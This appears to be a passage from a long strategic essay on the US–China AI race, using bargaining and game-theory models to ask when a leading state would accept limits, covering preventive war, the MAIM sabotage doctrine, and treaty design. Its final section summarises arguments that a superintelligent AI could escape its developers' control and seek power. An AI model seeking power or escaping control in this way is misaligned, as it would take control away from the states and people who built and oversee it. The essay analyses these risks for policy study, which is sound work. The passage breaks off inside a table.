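Any doubt that its lead is permanent gives the leader some incentive to bind itself, because a bad enough fall is then worth insuring against. But as q rises, the leader expects to bear the burden of the rules for longer and to need their protection less often. Averaging the two possible erosion rates understates how much the rules must protect. At q = 0.5 the average is 2.5% a year, and under the earlier formula the rules would need to protect only 2.1 times the net yearly burden. The correct figure is 3.1, because a leader whose lead is permanent bears that burden forever.

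In the running example, the leader gives up 2 units a year by binding itself and protects 3, a ratio of 1.5. It should bind itself only if it thinks the chance that its lead becomes permanent is below about 18%. If it feared revenge after its fall, so that the rules were worth 25 units a year to it instead of 3, it should bind itself as long as it thinks that chance is below about 85%.

The leader's estimate of q will also change with time. If it starts at q = 0.5 and is still ahead after twenty years, it should raise q to about 0.74, because a lead with a 5% chance of ending each year would probably have ended by then. The rules would now have to protect something worth 6.8 times their net cost. A government that was glad to sign could therefore come to regret the rules merely because it had not yet needed them.

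### How far to trust the forecast

Suppose advisers tell the government there is a 99% chance that its lead is permanent. If the government takes that figure at face value, it has almost no reason to accept rules. But if it thinks there is a 20% chance that the advisers' method is worthless, in which case it would put the chance of a permanent lead at 50%, its own estimate should be 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 89%. The protection required then falls from 204 times the net cost to 18 times.

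Doubting the experts strengthens the case for rules a great deal, but not enough in the running example. The rules would have to be worth about 36 units a year after the leader's fall, and they are worth 3. The same doubt can weaken the case a little when the advisers are certain that the lead will erode. A one-in-five chance that they are wrong would then raise q from 0 to 0.1 and the required ratio from 1.05 to about 1.3.

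Governments have good reason for this kind of doubt. Delaney points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development with spies. A government could know about every model its rival was training and still misjudge how those models would change the balance of power. He adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The leader and its rival may therefore disagree about whether a permanent lead is possible.

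### Before anyone has won

The risk of losing gives a state that is still racing a different reason to accept rules. Suppose the winner will get everything, worth 100 units, and the loser nothing. The two states could instead agree on rules that guarantee each 60. The guarantees add up to more than 100 because the rules spare both states the expense and danger of the race. The guaranteed share could be large because, according to Delaney, a world in which both the United States and China survive as major powers might still satisfy most American objectives.

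Suppose a state would get 100 units if it won the race, nothing if it lost, and 60 under the rules. If its chance of winning is p, it can expect 100p from the race, so it should prefer the rules if p is below 0.6. This assumes it values the hundredth unit as much as the first. A cautious state might instead value an outcome by its square root, so that 60 units are worth about 7.7 to it and 100 are worth 10. It should then prefer the rules if p is below about 0.77.

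Its rival, whose chance of winning is 1 − p, must also prefer the rules, so both will agree only if p is between 0.4 and 0.6, or between about 0.23 and 0.77 if both are cautious. If the race starts even and the leader's chances improve by two percentage points a month, an agreement on equal terms is possible only for the first five months, or about fourteen if both are cautious.

The states could also agree on unequal terms. At p = 0.8, the race is worth 80 units to the leader and 20 to its rival, so both would do better with an agreement that gave the leader 85 and the rival 35. Some agreement is always possible in this example, but the leader can demand more as its chances improve, so the rules it would accept limit it less and less.

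Overconfidence can prevent even that. If the true chances are equal but each state puts its own at 70%, each will hold out for more than 70 units, but there are only 120 to share under the rules. More information might bring the estimates closer together, but it might also show that one state was far ahead, and that state would then lose interest in equal terms.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries that choose between completely pausing the development of superintelligence and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model includes uncertainty about how much capability a country needs to succeed. When that uncertainty is very small, the outcome of a race is nearly settled in advance, which might encourage a confident frontrunner to race. When it is larger, neither country can count on winning.

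Caution about risk may not hold states back as the square-root calculation implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could develop technology safely or unsafely. Their measured attitudes to risk did not explain their choices well. Unsafe development came mainly from competition, early momentum and reactions to rivals, and it could persist even when players faced substantial personal risk. Governments have more time and more advisers than the players did, but they face the same competitive pressures. A state that would accept the rules while the race is even may change its mind when it starts to fall behind.

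### Rules chosen behind a veil

Uncertainty about who will win may also affect which rules states choose. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyzed this for citizens in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a citizen deciding how many people must agree before the group can act. If any one person can act for the whole group, others will often make decisions that harm her. If everyone must agree, she can block those decisions, but bargaining may never end. She chooses the rule that minimizes the total of these harms and the time and effort spent bargaining.

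She is selfish, but she cannot predict whether she will be on the winning or the losing side of later decisions. A rule that favours one side is of little use to her, so she chooses one that works well for an average member. Buchanan and Tullock compare her to someone discussing the rules of a game before the cards are dealt. To prefer a biased rule, she would have to foresee which issues would come up and how they would turn out, expect to gain more on them than she would lose on others, and get everyone else to agree to the rule.

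Oran Young, who studies international environmental agreements, applied this reasoning to treaties. His theory of how governments bargain over institutions, set out in *The politics of international regime formation*, drew partly on this work. *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) adopts the term "veil of uncertainty" from Buchanan's later work with Geoffrey Brennan, and distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People behind Rawls's veil do not know their place in society, whereas governments know who they are but may find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect them over the years.

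In a close AI race, each government might value a rule against using AI to overthrow other governments, because the rule would protect it if it lost. This adds to Ikenberry's argument, since a government could accept the rule out of self-interest even if it was sure that the winner's lead would be permanent.

But the veil helps only while it lasts, as Buchanan and Tullock recognized. They thought that a dominant group already in power "would never rationally choose" on economic grounds to give others an equal part in government. The group might do so for other reasons, but the people it invited in would seldom believe it was acting for their benefit. Buchanan and Tullock's theory requires enough movement between groups that no coalition can expect to win forever, and a state with a permanent lead would not meet that condition.

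Even that state would face some uncertainty. Buchanan and Tullock suggest that a dictator who could not foresee which issues would arise might choose rules that worked well for everyone, because he could not tell which biased rules would help him. But they also note that he could adopt the rule that only he decides. A permanent leader that kept every decision for itself would not need to predict the issues.

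Research on climate treaties offers some evidence about how often a veil of uncertainty helps cooperation. *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements* explains how uncertainty can make cooperation more successful, a surprising result of several earlier models, but argues that the necessary conditions usually don't hold. It also notes that uncertainty often gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

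### Waiting, or signing for a few years

Waiting can be sensible for a leader that expects to learn more. Suppose a leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be permanent or to erode at 5% a year, binding costs it 2 units a year, and the rules would protect 8 units a year if it lost its lead. Binding now is worth about 9 units in total. But if it will learn in three years which kind of lead it has, and can still get the same rules then, waiting is worth about 21, even after allowing for the chance that it falls during those three years with no protection.

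The calculation assumes that the offer stays open. Other states may learn that the lead is temporary when the leader does, and then ask for better terms. The leader will not sign if its lead proves permanent, so the weaker states have good reason to press for an agreement before anyone knows whether the lead will last, and the leader has good reason to delay.

One way for states to deal with not knowing who will lead is to sign an agreement with an end date. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that states often do not know how an agreement will divide the gains between them. They can sign for a fixed period, see how it works and then renegotiate. This limits how much any state can lose, so states may sign a short agreement when they would reject a permanent one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries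 promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, began in 1970 with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and any of them could end it from the last day of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan, which had accepted a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States, gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. The fixed term let the five powers agree in 1922, but it also gave a dissatisfied member an easy way to leave.

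Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, argues that scholars who explain treaties in this way have relied heavily on the finished texts and should also examine the bargaining that produced them. A treaty with an end date is consistent with Koremenos's theory, but governments may have chosen the date for another reason, such as resistance in a national parliament.

A short agreement also gives the leader poor insurance against losing its lead. Under a ten-year agreement, a leader whose lead proved permanent would be bound for only 8 discounted years instead of 20. But a leader whose lead erodes at 5% a year has only about a 40% chance of falling within ten years, and the rules would expire soon after it fell. Even if the lead had no chance of being permanent (q = 0), the protection the rules gave each year after the fall would have to be worth about 4.6 times what the leader gives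 up, on net, each year while it leads. With no end date, the protection would have to be worth only 1.05 times as much as the leader gives up. Fixed terms therefore suit states that are unsure who will win better than they suit a leader preparing for its own decline.

Agreements that expire may also suit some weaker states. Patell and Guest observe that adversaries who expect an American advantage to be temporary would need American restraint only until their own position improved. But if the lead turned out to be permanent, the agreement would expire while they still needed it.

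### How much rivals should know about each other

A government that does not know how strong its rivals are may race because it fears the worst. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this as a competition between two states to build a powerful but dangerous military technology. The states cannot sign treaties, and each can restrain itself only by putting effort into safety that it could have put into winning.

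Each state has a research capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance k is x − s. State 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably better performance wins. A state whose performance is 0.2 better than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10.

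The winner then uses the technology. With probability s it works, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is "enmity", the harm a state suffers if its rival succeeds. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to both. When η is 1, a state regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, each knows only its own, as in a race between secret programmes. In the third, both capabilities are public.

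More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. Knowledge of capabilities has mixed effects. If each state knows only its own capability, strong states can be careful, while weak ones take risks. If capabilities are public, states compete less when they are far apart in capability, but drastically reduce safety when they are close.

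The effect of a close race is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, the leader is perfectly safe with a gap of 0.9 or more, but the chance of disaster is 50% at a gap of 0.45 and 90% at a gap of 0.09.

Whether openness helps therefore depends on how decisive the race is. With μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, secrecy is riskier than openness when m is below about 6 and safer above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should reveal their capabilities early, while progress is uncertain, but that secrecy is safer near the end of a close race. AI may be heading for the worse situation, where openness is riskier, because the leading models are only months apart and a self-reinforcing lead would make small differences matter more.

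In the model, disaster is least likely when neither state knows its own capability. At the same values of μ and η, when the better performer always wins, the formulas give a 20% chance of disaster in that case, and about 49% if each state knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. A state that cannot tell whether it is strong or weak gains little by taking risks, much like the citizen choosing a constitution. But Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a limiting case, because a real state will have some idea of what it can build.

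Their historical examples show how mistaken estimates can cause a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000. By contrast, Americans had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme until the launch of Sputnik. That launch also sped up the American effort, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

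These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of secrecy and size of gap, and building many missiles is not the same as cutting corners on safety. The missile race also continued long after the United States learned that its estimates were wrong, so those estimates cannot explain all of it.

Their account of the atomic bomb fits the idea that agreement is easiest early. In 1939 and 1940 scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States and Britain were much more certain that a bomb was possible. American scientists had begun to hide their results, and the US government greatly increased its spending.

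The model also suggests that belief in a permanent lead could make a race worse. Enmity is high when losing would badly damage a state's security, and few losses would be worse than permanent subordination. In the extreme case above, with a gap of 0.45, lowering η from 0.9 to 0.45 eliminates the risk of disaster. Doubt about whether the winner would stay ahead should therefore make both sides more careful. When the loser can also cause a disaster, states become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

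Even states that would like to stop may keep racing if they cannot see what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits. If they cannot monitor each other perfectly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that governments can also mistake another side's reasonable hedging for aggression, and that officials within a single government may judge the same uncertainty differently.

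A leader might persuade a rival to leave the race by sharing technology with it. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the rival agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because keeping it serves both sides' interests. According to a summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the leader has an incentive to offer the pact only if the two are not too close in capability.

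That seems to contradict the earlier example, in which agreement on equal terms was easiest when the race was even, but the states are agreeing to different things. Two evenly matched states can both accept the same limits, but neither has much reason to drop out of the race. A state that is clearly behind loses less by dropping out, so the leader can compensate it without giving up much. The leader then keeps its lead, and the weaker state gets technology instead of a say in how the leader uses its power.

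## The risk of attack before the lead is complete

In an even race, neither state knows who will lose. Later, the weaker state may know that it will lose. If it also expects the leader's advantage to become permanent, it will expect never again to have as good a chance of getting its way by force. Political scientists call an attack preventive when a state strikes now because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. Fear of such an attack could give the leader a reason to accept limits even if it doesn't expect its own power to decline.

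During the atomic monopoly, as Groves's remarks of 1946 showed, the leader was the one tempted to attack, because the American lead was eroding. A leader that expected its lead to grow forever would be less tempted to attack, and its rival would be more tempted.

### Why the two states cannot simply make a deal

War destroys what both sides want, so there is nearly always a settlement that would leave each better off than fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states sometimes fail to reach it. One answer is that they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Powell thinks this explains much, but notes that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. His other answer is that states face a commitment problem. They cannot bind themselves to keep a deal, and their promises fail because everyone knows they will later gain by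 breaking them.

Suppose the leader and its rival share benefits of 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of them and give the other 80 to the winner. This year each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 a year from war. By next year AI will have raised the leader's chance to 95%. The leader could then expect 76 a year from war, so it will accept nothing less, and the rival will get 24.

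The rival would rather fight now for 40 than accept 24 later. Both states would prefer a lasting settlement that gave the leader 55 and the rival 45, and the leader would gladly promise one today. But the rival knows that the leader could get 76 next year. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would like such a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

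The leader could instead make concessions in advance. At a discount factor of 0.95, war this year is worth a total of 800 units to the rival. The table shows the most the rival could get without a war if power shifted in equal yearly steps and the leader handed over all 100 units every year until the shift was complete.

| Years the shift takes | Rival's total without war | Rival's total from war now |
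|---|---|---|
| 1 | 556 | 800 |
| 3 | 697 | 800 |
| 5 | 824 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,090 | 800 |

With these numbers, peace is possible only if the shift takes about five years or more. A faster shift leaves too little time to compensate the rival for what it is about to lose.

Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the states save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning jumps by Δ, patient states will fight when

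Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake (d = 0.2), a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, no jump is large enough, which is one possible explanation for why nuclear-armed states have avoided fighting each other.

A decisive advantage could undo that protection. In the formula, war is equally destructive before and after the shift, but a leader with a decisive advantage might win while destroying very little. Suppose war this year would destroy half of the 100 units, so that the rival expects 25 a year from fighting. If the leader would have a 95% chance of winning next year without any destruction, it would accept no less than 95, and the rival would get 5. The rival would then do better to fight this year.

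### What the rival would have to believe

The states in Powell's model know each other's strength and take whatever they could win by force. A real rival would be less sure. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the leader is on course to get one, and whether the leader would want to use it to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling".

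In one of their formal models, the rival holds off as long as the chance that the leader will turn on it is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss it would suffer if the leader did turn on it. Suppose the rival would lose 100 units if the leader turned on it and 25 units from a preventive war, including the risk that the war becomes nuclear. The rival should then attack only if it thinks the chance that the leader will turn on it is above 25%.

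| Decisive advantage is possible | Leader is on course for one | Leader would trample the rival | Expected loss | Is an attack worth 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 40 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | about 20 | No |

Each estimate assumes that the ones to its left hold. In the top row, the rival doubts the technology so much that it would not attack even if it put the chance of a hostile leader at 80%. In the middle row, it takes the technology seriously, and whether it attacks depends on how it judges the leader's intentions. The bottom row shows that the leader does not have to convince its rival that it is harmless, because an attack is no longer worthwhile once the rival puts the chance of trampling by a dominant leader below about 31%.

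The leader's government does not control all of these estimates. Companies build the most advanced American models. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research by Xiao that Patell and Guest cite. A company that boasts about superintelligence could therefore make its government look more threatening.

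Warnings about AI could have the same effect. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the American research organization RAND, sets out a framework for judging how the race might tempt states to go to war, either to secure AI's advantages or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a version of this work, summarizes it as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter also describes a dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders how much AI could change may move them from the top row of the table to the middle one, but not telling them means hoping that powerful AI will bring stability when it arrives.

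The table also assumes that an attack would certainly work. If it had only a 60% chance of stopping the leader, an attack in the middle row would prevent an expected loss of about 24 units, less than the 25 the rival would lose by attacking. Attacks that carry smaller losses for the rival can be worthwhile with a much lower chance of success. If a cyberattack lost the rival 2 units and had a 20% chance of stopping the leader, it would be worthwhile even in the top row, where it would prevent an expected loss of 3. A rival might therefore begin sabotage long before it would consider war.

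### Sabotage as a standing threat

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect rivals to reason in roughly this way, and think the result could be stable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state considering a bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by destroying data centres, and so would not try. In a short TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they imagine the United States threatening to sabotage a Chinese project on the verge of superintelligence, and China or Russia doing the same to an American one. They expect this mutual deterrence to become the default.

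Work by the political scientists Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs shows why such a threat could prevent war. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If its rivals can see the investment perfectly, the state knows that investing would provoke a preventive war, so it does not invest and nobody fights. In this theory, war requires uncertainty about what a state is building.

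MAIM therefore depends on rivals being able to see enough of each other's progress. Delaney thinks China probably could, because American AI projects are unlikely to keep out Chinese spies and an intelligence explosion would probably take long enough to notice. An unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could still surprise China. The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr is more sceptical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), he wrote that intelligence about the other side's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

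Even with good intelligence, a government would not know when to strike. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI improves by degrees, and Delaney notes that a leader could enlarge its data centres and training runs so gradually that no step seemed worth a war. His first reply is that vague threats can work, as when Russia holds back its aircraft near NATO countries without knowing exactly what would make NATO shoot one down. His second is that a rival would probably start with small acts of sabotage, which would show the leader where the limits were. Both replies make sense, but Russia gains very little from a stray aircraft, while a leader close to a decisive advantage might accept a good deal of sabotage to get it.

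The rival also needs a way to attack. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney answers that computing power is still concentrated in few places, and that planting malicious code in a training run, or even claiming to have done so, might stop the leader from trusting its own models. He adds that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could wreck electronics and power grids across much of the country, setting AI development back by years. But this last example supports Mazarr's argument, because it relies on nuclear weapons.

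Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and a misreading could lead to an attack. Powell's model shows how an advantage in striking first makes this worse. If whichever side attacks first has a 65% chance of winning, and war destroys 20 of the 100 units, each side expects 52 units from striking first. Since there are only 100 to divide, no settlement can give both sides that much.

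MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mazarr argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so striking first was futile. MAIM, by contrast, works only if a first strike on AI projects would succeed.

Delaney has estimated the odds for the case where the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States presses on. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that a world in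 which rivals carry out such threats would not be much safer than one in which they don't.

### Why a preventive war may not come

*Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* is a 2025 article by Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and L. Hoak in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Patell and Guest place it at the opposite extreme from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Much of what Delaney and Mazarr say about the difficulty of an attack supports the conclusion in the article's title. A rival would have to start a war with a nuclear power over a danger that might never appear, and it could usually try to catch up instead, perhaps with stolen models.

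The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Since 1945, as Delaney notes, no two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major war directly, but their leaders have considered it. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower believed that deterrence would work but feared that it might never end. Powell shows that a state can prefer fighting one war to bearing the burden of preparing for it forever. A rival that had to match a leader's spending on AI year after year could face the same choice.

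Eisenhower did not attack, and the United States paid for deterrence for decades. His restraint is some evidence that a government can see the logic of preventive war and still reject it, although he was protecting a nuclear lead and did not face permanent subordination. Full-scale war over AI therefore looks unlikely unless a rival is nearly certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. A rival would need much less certainty to attempt covert sabotage, and governments already carry out cyberattacks on one another in peacetime. Delaney suggests that Russia may have a stronger motive than China because it has little hope of catching up in AI.

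### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks the danger of a sudden takeover is small, because superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Even where AI makes great advances, people will need years to test discoveries and manufacture products. There would then be no single moment when one state could gain absolute dominance or its rival would have a reason to strike. In the earlier example, the shift would take ten years instead of one.

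Because he thinks the two countries trust each other too little to rely on the promises alone, his plan also has each of them gather better intelligence about the other's AI, keep up in development so that it never falls far behind, and make its society harder to disrupt. The last matters most to him, and it includes hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres, and protecting power grids and other infrastructure. The two states might also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly advise the United States to prepare for a rival's AI-enabled weapons and avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, without trying to win it or slow it down.

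The promise not to attack would limit a leader more than it seems to, because it would rule out interfering with rivals' AI projects, and such interference could make a temporary lead permanent.

But Mazarr's plan is most convincing when progress is slow and uneven, which is when states need it least, because no state can then expect a permanent lead soon and rivals have little reason for a preventive attack. He accepts that beliefs matter as much as facts, and that his reassurance could fail if one profound threshold appeared. He wrote that Chinese experts did not yet see such a moment approaching. Promises made in a calm period might not survive the discovery that one side was about to pull far ahead, and if they don't, his proposal relies mainly on resilience.

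### What the threat gives the leader reason to offer

A state whose power is growing usually wants peace, because it will be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the standard models, including Powell's, predict that rising states will not start wars. A leader on its way to a permanent lead should therefore be willing to make concessions to avoid being attacked before it gets there. If it sees a 20% chance of an attack that would leave it 50 units worse off, it should be willing to give up as much as 10 units for an agreement that removes the danger.

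The risk of attack gives the leader a real incentive to accept limits while it is not yet strong enough to be safe. Ikenberry's argument, by contrast, depends on the leader expecting to be weaker later. The incentive weakens as the lead grows, and once the rival can no longer do serious harm, the agreement is worth nothing to the leader. Whether the rival could still rely on it is a separate problem.

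Limits are only one way to avoid an attack. In the middle row of the table, the leader could remove the rival's reason to attack by halving the rival's fear of trampling, but defences that gave an attack only a 60% chance of success would also remove it. The leader could also hide its progress, so that the rival thought the leader less likely to be on course. It could hurry to finish before the rival was ready to strike, or threaten severe retaliation to make an attack worse for the rival. Delaney advises anyone who wants the United States to win the race to combine hardened data centres and threats of retaliation with credible promises not to crush China.

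Each alternative has drawbacks that might make limits more attractive. Defences take time and money to build, and Delaney thinks the delay could let China catch up. Secrecy creates the uncertainty that Monteiro and Debs consider necessary for war, and Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that not knowing a rival's strength makes it harder to negotiate a settlement. Speed makes the shift in power more abrupt, and abrupt shifts cause war in Powell's model. A leader that believed it was months from a decisive advantage might still choose speed, since the danger would soon be over.

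Limits on AI itself raise a further difficulty, because AI is the source of the leader's future strength. Powell compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up high ground is weaker in the next negotiation, so it may fear that one concession will lead to many. The bargaining theorist James Fearon showed that states can still settle such disputes peacefully if each concession shifts power only slightly. Powell calculates that a single concession is sure to cause war only if it changes the chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when d is 0.2. Tightening limits on computing power gradually would therefore be safer than agreeing to shut down a leading project all at once.

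The rival's best use of its bargaining power may be to demand limits on the lead itself. If the two states agreed to develop AI together slowly, as supporters of MAIM hope, the rival would keep its ability to do harm, and the leader would still have a reason to honour the agreement. Promises about how the leader will use a completed lead would not preserve that ability or the incentive it creates. Fear of attack can therefore restore a lasting incentive for restraint, but only by preventing the lead from becoming permanent.

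## The risk of losing control, to the AI or to those who command it

A leading state that no longer feared attack could still lose everything if its own AI stopped obeying it. This danger would remain however far its rivals had fallen behind, so even a state with a permanent lead could have a reason to accept limits. The few people who command the AI pose a similar danger, because if they used it to take power for themselves, the rest of the country would also lose control.

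### Why winning the race could be dangerous

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also imply that winning it would be dangerous. They take two such assumptions from people who want the United States to race and work out what else would follow, without claiming that the assumptions are true.

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
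2. Governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival.
3. The advantage would have to come from a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress.
4. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the winner.
5. A sudden leap would leave little time to learn how to control the AI, so loss of control would also be more likely.
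6. Racing would increase the danger, because each state would move effort from safety to speed.

Katzke and Futerman assume the first two and infer the rest from them. They also conclude that rivals would have reason to attack the project and that its success would give too much power to too few people.

An AI could escape control without anyone intending it. Its developers might describe its goals badly, or training might give it goals slightly different from the ones they described. Katzke and Futerman add that a very capable system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Methods that control a weaker system might fail on a far stronger one.

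The inference that the advantage must come suddenly is the most open to doubt. In Davidson's account of one economy outgrowing the rest, the leader pulls ahead over years, which would give it more time to test each new system. Katzke and Futerman consider this path unlikely because they expect the losing states to see the result coming and intervene, and gradual advances to spread across borders. If Davidson is right that a determined bloc could prevent that spread, a state could gain a lasting lead with much less risk than Katzke and Futerman describe.

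They also take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument shows that the risk would be higher if superintelligence could give a decisive advantage than if it could not, but a government that put the risk at 1% could accept the whole argument and still race.

### How much risk makes rules the better choice

Suppose that sole victory is worth 100 units to the leader and that losing control of the AI is worth nothing. If the leader accepted rules that slowed development and shared the results, it would have a 5% chance of losing control and would otherwise get 70 units. The rules are then worth 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 units. Racing is worth 100 × (1 − r), where r is the risk of losing control in a race, so the leader should prefer the rules if r is above 33.5%.

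If the outcome under the rules is worth 90 units instead of 70, the threshold falls to 14.5%. A state that expected AI to make every country rich might well value a shared outcome that highly.

These thresholds assume that the leader is certain to win the race. If it has an 80% chance of winning and gets nothing when its rival wins, racing is worth 80 × (1 − r).

| Value of the outcome under rules | Risk above which rules are better, if victory is certain | Risk above which rules are better, if the chance of victory is 80% |
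|---|---|---|
| 70 | 33.5% | 16.9% |
| 80 | 24% | 5% |
| 90 | 14.5% | any risk |

The thresholds also depend on how much safer the rules make development. If the risk under rules were 20% instead of 5%, a shared outcome of 70 would be worth only 56 units, and racing would be the better choice as long as its risk was below 44%.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state races even though it takes the danger seriously. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one and, if it holds back, a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese dominance no better than losing control, so it races. But this assumes that the United States would hold back alone. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would make holding back the better choice.

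They model the choice between an agreement and a race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 units if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing. It should hold back if p is above about 11%, so the states could cooperate without much trust.

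This example depends on the assumption that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. If it were better, each state would gain by cheating whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival keeps the agreement, a state that also keeps it can expect 66.5, while one that breaks it and wins can expect 100 × (1 − r), where r is the risk. Each state therefore gains by cheating on an honest partner only if the risk is below 33.5%, the threshold between the two games.

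Whether an agreement could hold depends partly on each government's estimate of r, and experts' estimates vary widely. If one government put the risk at 50% and the other at 10%, the second would be tempted to cheat on a treaty between them, and the first would know that.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The main reply is in Situational Awareness, where Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be dangerous and concludes that the United States needs a longer lead. He thinks that with a two-year lead, it could use some of the time to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or to move much of its computing power to safety research. He thinks a two-month lead would be too short for either.

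A simple model supports both sides of this dispute. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Their model is essentially the earlier race between two states, but with any number of teams and with the better performer always winning.

More teams can make the race more dangerous. If no team knows its own capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(nη), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams, μ is again the highest possible capability and η is again the enmity. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety again depends on its lead over the second team, which tends to shrink as more teams join. With the values used earlier (μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9), the formulas give these chances of disaster.

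| Number of teams | No team knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
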